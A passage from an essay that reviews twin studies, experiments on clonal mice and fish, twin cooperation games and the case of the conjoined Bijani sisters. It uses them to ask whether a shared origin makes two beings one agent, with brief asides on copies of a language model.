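Estimates for politics in general are also high. ScienceNordic's *Political colour is half genetic* describes a study of 12,000 twin pairs that attributed up to 60 per cent of the differences in political commitment, voting and ideology to genes. For religious values, Schermer and colleagues cite a heritability of 52 per cent, estimated from twins raised together and apart.

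Utilitarian attitudes come close to agent-neutral goals. The psychologist Timothy Bates recently measured them in Australian twins, according to PsyPost's *twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*. One part of the scale he used measures impartial beneficence, a commitment to everyone's welfare without favour to any person or group. The other measures willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Heritability was 58 per cent for the first and 42 per cent for the second. The correlation between identical twins is the sum of heritability and the effect of the shared environment, so it should be at least about 0.58 for impartial beneficence.

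Spouses can match this closely without a common origin, and nobody concludes from this that they are one agent. A meta-analysis that Kandler and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. That is higher than the identical-twin correlation for any of Schwartz's values in the German and Australian surveys. Couples usually don't share a childhood, but they choose each other partly for their views.

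### Change with age

Most evidence on attitudes suggests that twins do not drift apart after they leave home. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood. The heritability of religious values rose from 29 to 41 per cent, while the share of variation due to the common environment fell from 44 to 37 per cent. Adding the two shares gives identical-twin correlations of 0.73 and 0.78, so the twins remained about as alike, but genes accounted for more of their similarity. Earlier work on liberal and conservative views also found little genetic influence in adolescents and a substantial one after age 21.

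In the 2025 study, Kandler and colleagues compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They expected the same pattern, but the genetic share did not grow significantly with age. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings was negligible at 15 and clear in the adults. The researchers suspect that adult twins talk about politics more, both with each other and with mutual friends. However, the three groups were different people born in different years, so the difference may reflect their generation rather than their age.

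If the suspicion is right, some of the twins' political likeness comes from conversation. Each sister hears the other's arguments and makes up her own mind, as friends do. They become more alike by persuading each other, which would be unnecessary if a single decision process already governed both.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* covers 2,471 Danish twins who answered three surveys over ten years. Both genes and environment helped keep their views stable, but only the environment explained why views changed. The shared environment alone explained changes on social questions, so co-twins tended to move in the same direction. On economic questions, separate experiences also explained some of the change, and some pairs moved apart.

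Average values also vary with age. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, surveyed 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons. The oldest scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher than the youngest on a group of values that includes loyalty, authority and purity. Co-twins are the same age, so in a sample that mixes young and old pairs, their shared age alone would make their values look similar. Researchers therefore usually remove the effect of age before they compute the correlations.

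### Wanting alike

Two sisters who both wanted to be in charge of a family business would clash even if a perfect test showed a correlation of 1 on every value. Power and achievement are agent-relative values, meaning that they concern a person's own advancement, as Nezlek (2024) explains in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*. Nezlek found that students with a competitive or individualist outlook scored higher on them than cooperative students did. Both values belong to the self-enhancement group, where the Israeli identical twins matched best, with a correlation of 0.45, so these children were most alike in the values most likely to make them rivals.

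Other values conflict less, but whom or what they apply to still depends on the person, as it did with Jack and Oskar's loyalty. A twin who scores high on benevolence, which is care for the people around her, looks after her own children and friends.

Of the surveyed values, universalism and impartial beneficence are the closest to agent-neutral goals. Twins with the same high score on these may really want the same outcomes, but that would give them only one of the three marks of a single agent.

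A correlation cannot be used to tell whether a pair of answers came from one decision or two. Two women with the same values would produce scores that match as well as if one woman had filled in both forms. A single person tested twice does not always give perfectly matching answers either. The Minnesota retest correlation of 0.89 is barely above the 0.88 for identical twins on authoritarianism, although the two figures come from different tests. Likewise, consistent answers about values from copies of a language model do not show whether the copies are one agent or several. Counting the agents requires knowing how the answers came about, for instance whether a change of mind in one copy would by itself change what the other does.

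## Clonal mice and fish raised in the same conditions

Twins might differ in their values because they lead different lives. Even sisters in one house have different friends and teachers. Someone who thinks that a shared origin makes a single agent could therefore say instead that beings with the same genome and the same surroundings would stay alike and be one agent. No one can raise human twins under laboratory control, but biologists have raised genetically identical animals in nearly identical conditions.

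### Forty mice in one enclosure

Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 young female mice in one large enclosure for three months. The mice came from an inbred strain, in which new mutations account for only 8 to 12 single-letter differences across the whole genome. The enclosure was about six feet square and six feet tall, according to National Geographic, with tubes, nesting boxes, flower pots and toys. Each mouse had a radio tag in its neck, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with notes as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*.

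Distance is a poor measure of exploration, because a mouse can run back and forth between two spots all night. The team therefore used a measure they called roaming entropy. If pᵢ is the share of its time that a mouse spends at antenna i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A mouse that stays at one antenna scores 0, one that divides its time equally between two antennas scores 1, and one that divides its time equally among all 20 scores the maximum, log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3.

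Freund and colleagues averaged each mouse's roaming entropy over each of four 24-day periods and added the averages into a running total. From the first period to the last, the variance of this total between mice rose 22-fold, from 0.001 to 0.022. This exaggerates how far the mice moved apart, because if every mouse had repeated its first score, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would still have grown 16-fold (4²). But in that case a mouse's first score would also have predicted exactly how fast its total grew, and they found no significant relation between the two. Most of the final differences must therefore have emerged during the three months.

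*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later experiment with 38 mice that avoided the problem by scoring each three-week block separately. The differences still grew, as some mice went on roaming widely while others settled into a smaller range.

Freund's team also counted new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Mice that roamed more widely had more of them, with a correlation of 0.46, so roaming statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. The number of antenna contacts had no significant correlation with new neurons (0.13), which suggests that how widely a mouse roams matters more than how much it moves. According to the review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, it is still unclear whether new neurons help cause the differences in behaviour. In *Natural variations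 of adolescent neurogenesis and anxiety predict the hierarchical status*, the growth of new neurons in adolescent inbred mice predicted their adult social rank, so differences in the brain may sometimes precede differences in behaviour.

In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages. The enriched group varied more from mouse to mouse, but only in some traits.

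### Fish separated at birth

The mice lived together, so their interactions may have made them different, for instance if some dominated and others avoided them. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, removed this influence in a study of the Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish. All Amazon mollies are female, and daughters are clones of their mothers. A female must mate with a male of a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young inherit none of his DNA.

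The researchers took 12 newborns from each of eight broods, whose mothers were sisters. Four fish from each brood lived alone from birth, four spent their first week together, and four stayed together for 28 days. A fish living alone had a quarter of a tank, with sponge walls that let water and smells through but blocked its view of the others. At seven weeks, the team put each fish in a round white arena and filmed it for five minutes to measure how far it swam. Each fish took the test four times, once every other day.

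They then calculated repeatability, which measures how consistently individuals differ:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Repeatability would be 0 if the fish varied only from one day to the next, and 1 if each fish always swam its own distance. The team expected a value near 0 for the isolated fish but found 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.52. The other two groups had repeatabilities of 0.35 and 0.29, so living with sisters did not make the fish more individual. The fish had no inherited differences that could explain these results. In a twin study, all the lasting differences between them would count as non-shared environment.

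To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during daylight for their first 70 days, taking about 924,000 pictures of each fish (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). The repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day. Fish that were faster than the others in the first week still tended to be faster in the tenth, and the gaps between fish widened. Something before birth probably made them different, although Laskowski and colleagues note that the fish may also have had different experiences in the few hours before they reached their tanks.

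Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies for four weeks and found that repeatability was low at first and then rose. Over the whole period, a fish's mother accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in swimming speed and the individual fish for 6 per cent. For time spent near a shelter, the mother accounted for 2 per cent and the individual for 27 per cent. The 2022 study found no effect of the mother, but it had fewer mothers and fewer fish, so some of the differences in speed that seemed to be between individuals may have been differences between broods.

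Even then, the restated claim would fail, because the broods differed even though they belonged to the same clone and their mothers had grown up in similar conditions. Gallagher and colleagues could not trace the mothers' influence to the mothers' own behavior. They suspect differences in nourishment, hormones or chemical marks on the DNA.

Half of these fish lived in water that smelled of a predator. They swam more slowly and hid more than the other fish, but differed from one another just as much as the others did.

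Genes do matter, though. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, compared five inbred lines of crickets with an outbred line. Repeatability was 0.15 in the inbred crickets and 0.41 in the outbred ones, and individuals in three of the inbred lines hardly differed. The average across animal species is 0.37, according to a meta-analysis they cite, so the mollies in the 2017 study were about as individual as most animals, while the inbred crickets were much less so. The researchers had collected the cricket data for other purposes and call their test exploratory, but it suggests that a shared genome can make animals behave very similarly in some species, and that the mollies' individuality may be partly due to how they reproduce. A mother who can only produce clones may benefit if her daughters vary, since some are then more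 likely to suit whatever conditions they meet.

### How human co-twins differ from the start

In *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021), Jonsson and colleagues found that human co-twins differ by about five early mutations. They sequenced the genomes of nearly 400 pairs and of the twins' parents, spouses and children. Comparing the twins with their parents shows which mutations are new. A new mutation that a twin has in her blood and also passes on to a child probably arose very early, before the cells that make blood separated from those that make eggs. In about 15 per cent of pairs, one twin had a substantial number of early mutations that the other lacked.

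Most such mutations may have little effect. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins* covers 30 healthy pairs and reports that mutations were more frequent in the parts of the genome that don't code for proteins.

Twins also come to differ in the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA, which affect how active a gene is without changing its sequence. Freund and colleagues cite a study in which these marks differed more between older co-twins than between young adult ones. Laskowski and colleagues cite evidence that the marks diverge along with twins' other traits over a lifetime. But smoking can also change the marks, so differences in twins' habits may cause the divergence.

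Chance alone can sometimes have large effects. Early in a girl's development, each of her cells switches off one of its two X chromosomes, mostly at random. If one twin's cells switch off the healthy copy of a gene more often than her sister's do, only she may fall ill. *Two cases of atypical twinning* lists haemophilia and Duchenne muscular dystrophy among the diseases in which this may explain why only one identical twin is ill.

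Chance also affects how brains are wired. Certain neurons in fruit flies are wired less symmetrically in some individuals than in others, and *Family-based selection* cites work in which the degree of asymmetry predicted how a fly orients towards objects.

### How small differences grow

A small accident at the start of life could fade away. Whether it lasts depends on how development proceeds, as Ehlman, McNamara and colleagues, in *Gradual development and chance beget individuality*, show with a simple model. They simulated 500 animals that all start with the same value of a trait, b, and change a little at each step:

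bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a random nudge with mean 0 and variance σ². Each step starts where the last one ended, so the nudges add up, and after t steps the variance between animals is tσ². Repeatability soon comes close to 1, although all the animals follow the same rule and none of them affects the nudges it receives.

Behaviour can also change what an animal meets next. A simple way to include this is to multiply the current value by a number a:

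bₜ₊₁ = a·bₜ + εₜ

If a is above 1, each difference produces more of the same. If a is below 1, the animals drift back towards a common value. When a is not exactly 1, the variance after t steps is

σ²(a²ᵗ − 1)/(a² − 1)

After 20 steps, the variance is 20σ² without feedback, about 211σ² if a = 1.1, and about 5σ² if a = 0.9. So animals can become very different if their differences reinforce themselves even slightly, while an equally slight pull towards a common value keeps them similar.

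Competition can provide this kind of feedback. The biologists Matthew Zipple and Michael Sheehan studied genetically identical mice living outdoors, where males fought over territory. Zipple told WHCP (2025) that a male who happens to win a fight over food grows bigger than his twin and is then more likely to win the next one. The males soon split into those with access to resources and those without, while the females, who did not compete this way, stayed similar to one another. *Genetically identical mice express alternative reproductive tactics depending on social conditions* (Zipple, Vogt and Sheehan, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that such mice also differ in their reproductive tactics.

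Learning can work in a similar way. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested thousands of fruit flies from 88 wild-type lines, each genetically uniform, in small Y-shaped mazes. One arm of the maze was green and two were blue. For half the flies, the green arm gave a mild shock. A fly that happened to be in the green arm when the test began got a shock at once, while the others got one only when they first walked in. This accident of position still affected how flies behaved many choices later. Among control flies, who never received a shock and so had nothing to learn, its effect soon disappeared. (A chance difference in the first words that two copies of a language model produce can have lasting effects for a similar reason, because each copy continues from its own text.)

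The test lasted only about 20 minutes, however, and learning explained much less of the flies' behaviour than their genes and earlier lives did.

The mollies' widening differences are weaker evidence of feedback. Laskowski and colleagues point out that biologists usually take such a pattern as a sign of feedback, but the simulated animals of Ehlman and colleagues also grew more different over time in the version without it.

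### Activity, goals and equal surroundings

Most of these experiments measured how much the animals move, where they go and how often they hide. None measured anything like human values. A fish that swims a lot and a sister that stays near the shelter may both want food and safety. The experiments therefore show that clones can behave differently, but they don't show that clones have different goals.

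The male mice come closest to having conflicting goals. Each wanted the food for himself, which is an agent-relative goal, and they fought over it even though they shared a genome.

The animals' surroundings were also never exactly the same. The temperature in the mollies' tanks could vary by up to 1 °C, and food may have drifted unevenly through the water. Even mouse mothers from the same inbred strain care for their young differently, and *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that the pups' behaviour varies with the care they receive. A defender of the restated claim can therefore say that no one has tested it properly.

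No one could give animals that share a space exactly equal surroundings. When one mouse is asleep in a nesting box, her surroundings are the inside of the box, while her sister's include an occupied box. Separate tanks avoid this problem but still differ in small ways. If the claim requires exactly equal surroundings, it doesn't apply to any of these animals, or to human twins.

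## Twins playing cooperation games with each other

Psychologists can create a conflict between human twins by having them play a game with the same rules and rewards for both. This conflict is milder than the male mice's fights over food. Games also come closer than questionnaires to testing for a common decision process, because the result depends on how the twins' choices combine.

### The prisoner's dilemma

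The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Ellen, each choose in secret whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points they earn, with Ruth's first.

| | Ellen cooperates | Ellen defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ellen cooperates, Ruth gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ellen defects, Ruth gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So Ruth does better by defecting whatever Ellen does, and so does Ellen whatever Ruth does. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

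This is a dilemma only because the sisters have separate stakes. Suppose Ruth wants the largest total, no matter who gets it. If Ellen cooperates, Ruth can make the total 6 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. If Ellen defects, Ruth can make it 5 by cooperating or 2 by defecting. Cooperating gives the larger total whatever Ellen does, so an agent who controlled both players and wanted only the largest total would face no dilemma.

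Twins can have separate stakes without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that people who rationally pursue their individual goals, whatever those are, may all do worse than if they had not. If Ruth played for a children's hospital and Ellen for an animal shelter, and each cared only about her own charity, both would defect and each charity would get 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

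Cooperation, on the other hand, does not prove that players have common stakes, because selfish players may cooperate if they will meet again. Suppose Ellen cooperates until Ruth defects and then defects for good. Over ten rounds, Ruth earns 30 points by always cooperating, but only 5 + 9 = 14 by always defecting. (She could earn 32 by defecting in the tenth round only, when Ellen can no longer retaliate.) If nobody knows which round is the last, and there is always a probability w of another, Ruth does at least as well by always cooperating as by always defecting when

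3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. Twins who live together nearly always expect another round of some sort, so even a selfish twin has good reason to cooperate.

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game in which each twin could cooperate with, compete with or exploit the other. They predicted that more closely related partners would cooperate more. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and did so more consistently over time.

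The two kinds of pair differed in degree, and Ruth's ten rounds show why this is weak evidence of common goals. An identical twin who wanted only the largest total would have had no reason to exploit her sister or to base her next move on her sister's last one.

Identical twins seem to cooperate more because of who their partner is, not because they are more cooperative people in general. *Social Development of Twins* (DiLalla, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which Segal and her colleagues paired twins aged 8 to 12 with a twin from another family. Identical twins cooperated no more than fraternal twins did with these unfamiliar partners. DiLalla also filmed five-year-olds playing for 20 minutes with a child they had never met. In the second half of the session, raters gave identical twins an average of 2.52 out of 5 for friendly and helpful behaviour, fraternal twins 2.57, and children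 without a twin 2.79.

### A quarrel over a shared reward

Identical twins don't always get on better than fraternal twins, even when they have nothing to gain by exploiting each other. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, tested 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged 7 to 9, on a marble-pull task. In the usual version of this task, two children sit at opposite ends of a table and hold strings attached to a small block with a marble inside. If one child pulls and the other lets go, the child who pulls gets the marble, but if both pull, the block comes apart and neither gets it.

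Loh and Elliott tested twins under two reward systems. In the first, the twins could do well only by taking turns, so each had to let the other have a marble and trust that her own turn would come. Fraternal twins competed more than identical twins under this system, as the researchers had predicted. In the second system, every success rewarded both children. This should have been easier, since a child gained nothing by beating her twin, but the identical twins were markedly more competitive than the fraternal ones and fought over which end of the apparatus to use.

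Loh and Elliott checked whether the result could be explained by how parents said they treated the children, whether the families believed the twins were identical, or how much time and how many activities the twins shared. None of these explained it. The researchers suggest instead that dominance is uncertain or unstable between identical twins. In many pairs of children, one usually gets her way, so the pair settles a trivial question, such as which end to use, without a fight. If two sisters are equally strong and equally stubborn, neither has much reason to expect the other to give in.

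This would also help explain why the identical twins did better when rewards alternated, since taking turns settles whose end comes next. But Loh and Elliott proposed this explanation only after the result surprised them, and they studied just 55 pairs. A direct test would be to record which twin usually gets her way and see whether pairs without a leader quarrel more.

If the result is sound, it shows that twins can share goals without sharing a decision process. As far as the marbles went, either end would have served both twins equally well, but they still had to settle on one, and each child decided for herself. The children may also have had separate goals unrelated to marbles. If each wanted to be the one who chose, that goal was agent-relative, and a more equal pair would have fought harder over it.

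The Singapore result and that of Segal and Hershberger are consistent if one compares similar situations, although a later paper on infant twins, *Cooperative and competitive attitudes*, treats them as contradictory. In the prisoner's dilemma and in the marble task with alternating rewards, each twin was tempted to take something at the other's expense, and identical twins cooperated better in both. They did worse only when there was no such temptation and the pair just had to agree who would do what. The studies also differed in age, since all of Segal and Hershberger's players were older than the oldest child in Singapore.

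Simulated clones have a similar difficulty in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* simulated the evolution of hunters and always paired each one with its own clone. The populations began by hunting only hares, and cooperative hunting evolved in just 4 of 30 runs. In two more runs, stags made up over three quarters of the prey. Pairing hunters with clones did help, since stags made up less than a quarter of the prey when hunters weren't paired this way. But most populations of paired clones still never evolved to hunt together reliably.

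### Giving the same answer without talking

Identical twins do better when success means giving the same answer. The economist Thomas Schelling described situations in which two people have identical interests but must coordinate without communicating. Psychologists call success at this "tacit coordination". Segal and her colleagues tested it in *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* (2008), with 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", all aged 7 to 13.

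Virtual twins are unrelated children of nearly the same age who grow up as siblings, usually because a family adopts two babies or adopts one and has another. According to the overview *Virtual Twins (VTs)*, adopted children must join the family before their first birthday, and the siblings must be no more than nine months apart and in the same school year. Like fraternal twins, they share a home and an age, but they are not close genetic relatives.

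Each child answered a list of questions under two sets of instructions. In the individual condition, the children gave their own answers. In the coordination condition, they answered as if they had discussed each question with their sibling and reached an agreement. The researchers counted how many answers matched within each pair. Identical twins had the most matches in both conditions, followed by fraternal twins and then virtual twins.

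Two people can give matching answers because they have the same tastes or because each has worked out what the other will say. Suppose that two people with exactly the same tastes, asked to name a flower, each say "rose" 60 per cent of the time, "tulip" 30 per cent and "daisy" 10 per cent. If they answer independently, the chance of a match is

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

So even perfectly alike twins match less than half the time. If they try to match, and both realise that "rose" is the most likely answer, they will match every time.

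Now suppose one of them prefers tulips and says "tulip" 60 per cent of the time and "rose" 30 per cent. When each answers for herself, the chance of a match falls to 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.37. Trying to match may make things worse, because they fail if each names her own favourite or if each names the other's. They succeed only if both settle on the same twin's favourite, which is much like agreeing on one end of the marble apparatus.

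Likeness makes prediction easier. An identical twin can predict her sister's answer by asking herself what she would say, without any special insight into her sister's mind, but each twin still has to make her own prediction.

The individual condition measures how often a pair matches through likeness alone, and the increase in the coordination condition measures how much trying to match adds. Suppose identical twins matched on 8 of 20 questions in the individual condition and 12 in the coordination condition, while fraternal twins matched on 5 and 9 (the figures are invented). Both groups would have gained 4 matches by trying, so the identical twins' higher score in the coordination condition would come entirely from their existing lead. They would have to gain more than the fraternal twins to show that they were better at predicting each other.

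*Meeting of minds* (McGuire, Marelich and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Identical twins again matched more often than fraternal twins, and across all pairs, twins matched more often when they tried to coordinate than when they answered for themselves. The gap between identical and fraternal pairs was larger for some types of question than for others. *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination* (Niculae, Segal and Marelich, 2020) used questions such as "name a book" and also found that identical twins matched more often than fraternal twins and that trying to coordinate increased matches.

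Shared tastes alone cannot explain the increase, because the twins' tastes had not changed between the two conditions. The twins changed their answers to fit what they expected from each other. But these two effects do not establish that identical twins are better at this than fraternal twins, and McGuire and colleagues note that the 2008 results may partly reflect the twins' similar behaviour.

Being alike helps two people when they must do the same thing, but it can hinder them when they must do different things. Two sisters who think of the same book succeed, while two who both pull the string lose the marble. A single agent could handle either task equally well, since it could give its two bodies the same answer or different jobs.

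### Twins who play against strangers

In most economic experiments with twins, each twin plays strangers rather than the co-twin, and the researchers compare how the two behaved. A common choice is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People routinely refuse small offers, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money, presumably to punish the proposer for being unfair.

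Björn Wallace and his colleagues recruited 329 pairs from the Swedish twin registry for this game, according to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*. Each twin played once as proposer and once as responder, each time with a random partner. Genetic differences accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in how people responded to unfair offers. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports that the average player would accept no less than about a third of the money. An identical twin's limit helped to predict her sister's, while a fraternal twin's did not. Identical twins were also more likely than fraternal twins to play with the same strategy, according to MIT News' *Genes influence people's choices in economics game*.

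In a newer experiment, reported in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put 48 identical and 45 fraternal pairs in a brain scanner and showed each twin 48 offers. Half the offers supposedly came from real people, but the researchers had fixed all of them in advance, with shares between 4 and 50 per cent. They used a mathematical model to separate how strictly each twin judged unfairness from how quickly she adapted her expectations to the offers. Both were moderately heritable.

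Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, used a game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Each of four players received 20 points and chose how many to invest. The researchers multiplied the total investment by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four. Each point invested returned only 0.4 points to the investor but produced 1.6 for the group. If everyone invested everything, each would end with 32 points instead of 20. A player who kept all 20 while the other three invested all of theirs would end with 20 + 24 = 44.

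Co-twins sat on opposite sides of a hall, and nobody knew who was in her group. If the grouping was random, co-twins had about a one in ten chance of sharing a group in an average session of 32 people. Players first chose an investment without knowing what others would do, then said what they would invest for each possible average investment by the others, from 1 to 20 points. On average they invested more when others invested more, but about one player in six always chose the same amount.

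The next table compares identical twins across games. The correlations for every game except the public goods game are calculated as 1 − e², where e² is the estimate of the non-shared environment cited by Hiraishi and colleagues. In a dictator game, one player decides alone how much to give away. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, hoping she will return some of it after the experimenter has increased it.

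| Game and choice | Identical-twin correlation |
|---|---|
| Ultimatum: response to offers | 0.42 |
| Dictator (modified): amount given | 0.31 |
| Trust: money sent, US / Sweden | 0.18 / 0.32 |
| Trust: money returned, US / Sweden | 0.29 / 0.34 |
| Public goods: others' investment unknown | 0.05 |
| Public goods: others invest 16–20 points | 0.21 |

These correlations are mostly lower than the 0.5 typical of personality. At a correlation of 0.05, identical twins would fall on the same side of the median about 52 per cent of the time, hardly more often than strangers. However, a single decision in a single game is a noisy measure of a person, and the public goods experiment had only 98 identical pairs, so the true correlations could be considerably higher. The causes may also differ between closely related choices. *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* reports an experiment in which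 genes partly explained people's disposition to trust but not to distrust, which depended instead on the upbringing that twins share.

Even much higher correlations would show only that twins have similar strategies, meaning that they would respond alike to similar situations whether or not they ever met. Joint action requires that two people's choices fit together because each takes account of the other, or because one decision covers both. If Ruth and Ellen each refuse a stranger's offer of a tenth of the money, their choices match, but Ellen would have refused even if Ruth had stayed at home. The marble task and tacit coordination do involve joint action, or at least attempts at it, because one twin's success depends on what the other does.

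### Why identical twins cooperate more

Kinship is the explanation with the longest history in biology. The biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative when

r > c/b

where r is their genetic relatedness, c the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of worker ants, which have no young of their own but help the queen, their relative, to reproduce and so pass on genes they share with her. Relatedness is 1 for identical twins and averages 1/2 for fraternal twins.

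In the prisoner's dilemma, if Ellen cooperates, Ruth loses 2 points by cooperating too (3 instead of 5) and Ellen gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so c/b = 2/3. If Ellen defects, Ruth loses 1 point by cooperating and Ellen gains 4, so c/b = 1/4. Identical twins' relatedness is above both ratios, so by this rule they should always cooperate. Fraternal twins' relatedness is between the two, so they should cooperate with a twin who defects but defect against one who cooperates, which hardly anyone would expect of real sisters. Because laboratory points are not offspring, the theory is better read as a broad prediction that identical twins will help each other more.

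A large experiment with young children did not support even this broad prediction. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) describes how 139 identical and 302 fraternal same-sex pairs, aged six and a half, worked on a task for themselves and then for their twin. Identical twins did not work significantly harder for each other than fraternal twins did. Identical twins matched each other's effort more closely than fraternal twins did when the children worked for themselves, but the two kinds of pair matched about equally closely when they worked for their twin. The researchers take this as support for reciprocity, in which a child works for a twin who does the same for her, whether the twins are identical or fraternal.

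The same figures are evidence against the idea that identical twins treat each other's rewards as their own. If each child had worked as hard for her sister as for herself, the correlations would have been the same in both conditions, and identical twins would have matched more closely in both.

Emotional closeness may explain cooperation between twins that kinship alone does not. Identical twins report a stronger attachment than fraternal twins, according to a survey of 28,169 sibling relationships cited in *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression*. *Virtual Twins (VTs)* adds that identical twins trust each other more than other siblings do and have more friends in common. They share 82 per cent of their friends, against 67 per cent for fraternal twins of the same sex and 62 per cent for virtual twins of the same sex. A twin may cooperate because she is fond of her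 sister, or even feels at one with her. This is compatible with an explanation based on kinship, since natural selection could have favoured cooperation between relatives by making them fond of each other. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* points out that an animal or person has to recognise relatives to favour them. Growing up close to someone who looks like you could serve as a cue.

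Similarity could produce more cooperation even without any special concern for the other twin. Suppose half of all people cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move, while the other half always defect. In a single round, half of all choices are cooperative, however people are paired. Over ten rounds, two copiers cooperate throughout, but a copier paired with a defector cooperates only in the first round. About 28 per cent of all choices are therefore cooperative if pairs form at random, compared with 50 per cent if both members of every pair are of the same type. Some philosophers go further and argue that a player who expects her partner to choose as she does has a reason to cooperate on that basis alone.

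Segal and Hershberger tried to separate these influences by comparing pairs' choices with the twins' similarity in IQ and their social closeness. This is difficult with twins raised together, because identical twins are more closely related than fraternal twins and also tend to be socially closer and more alike. Virtual twins grow up together but are unrelated, and their low scores in tacit coordination suggest that sharing a home is not enough to make siblings think of the same answer. Identical twins raised apart could help separate the effect of closeness from those of relatedness and similarity if they played the prisoner's dilemma at their first meeting, before they had become close.

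## Conjoined twins with different plans: the Bijani and Hogan sisters

Conjoined twins are identical twins who never fully separated. Chou (2003), in *Recent cases renew attention toward conjoined twins*, puts their frequency at about one birth in 100,000. They share a genome, an upbringing and nearly every situation they are in, so they come closer than any other people to the identical surroundings that biologists tried to give their mice and fish.

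Twins joined at the head are much rarer. *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* describes them as having two trunks, four arms and four legs, and cites a review in which about 30 per cent of such pairs had some joined brain tissue. Ladan and Laleh Bijani had separate brains, while a thin band of tissue links the brains of Krista and Tatiana Hogan.

### Ladan and Laleh Bijani

The Bijani sisters were born in Iran in 1974. Ladan, the more talkative of the two, wanted to be a lawyer, and Laleh wanted to be a journalist. They could not attend different lectures, so both took a law degree. The Taipei Times (2003) described a lifetime of compromises, from their choice of career to when they woke up each day.

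"We are two completely separate individuals stuck to each other," Ladan Bijani told reporters, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Iranian twins long for separate lives* (2002). The twins' neurosurgeon, Keith Goh, said they had two separately functioning brains in one skull.

The Bijani sisters had been trying to separate since childhood, according to The Star's *Twins had been trying to go separate ways since childhood*. In 1996 they went to Germany, where doctors thought an operation too dangerous. They tried again after Goh and his colleagues in Singapore separated two infant girls from Nepal in 2001. Doctors in Singapore tested the Bijanis for months, and a medical ethics committee approved the surgery, according to Voice of America's *Singapore Doctors to Operate on Adult Siamese Twins* (2003).

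No one had ever separated adult twins joined at the head. The Dartmouth's *Conjoined Iranian twins undergo marathon surgery* put the chance that both would survive at 50-50. The operation began on 6 July 2003. On the second day the surgeons found a blockage in a vein they had grafted and considered stopping. Singapore's National Library Board (2005) records that the surgeons continued after the sisters' closest friends told them that both wanted to be separated under all circumstances. Ladan and Laleh, both 29, died on the afternoon of 8 July, within 90 minutes of each other. A coroner found that they had lost too much blood through vessels undetected before the surgery.

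Accounts of what they planned to do after the operation differ in detail. According to the Mail & Guardian, Laleh hoped to work as a journalist in Tehran, while Ladan wanted to earn a graduate degree and live with their parents in Shiraz. The National Library Board says only that Laleh wanted to live and work in Tehran and that Ladan was considering a return to Shiraz. Other accounts have Laleh studying journalism first. The Taipei Times later reported (2003) that Ladan wanted to become a lawyer, which is compatible with earning a further degree but isn't the same plan. All the accounts that mention where they would live have them in different cities.

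### Having to act together

The Bijanis had the same degree and the same address, and they made the same journeys. Their joined bodies guaranteed this match in behavior, so it is no evidence of what either of them wanted.

We can model their choice of degree as a small bargaining problem. Using invented figures, suppose each sister gains 3 points from studying her preferred subject, 1 from studying her sister's, and 0 if they can't agree and study nothing.

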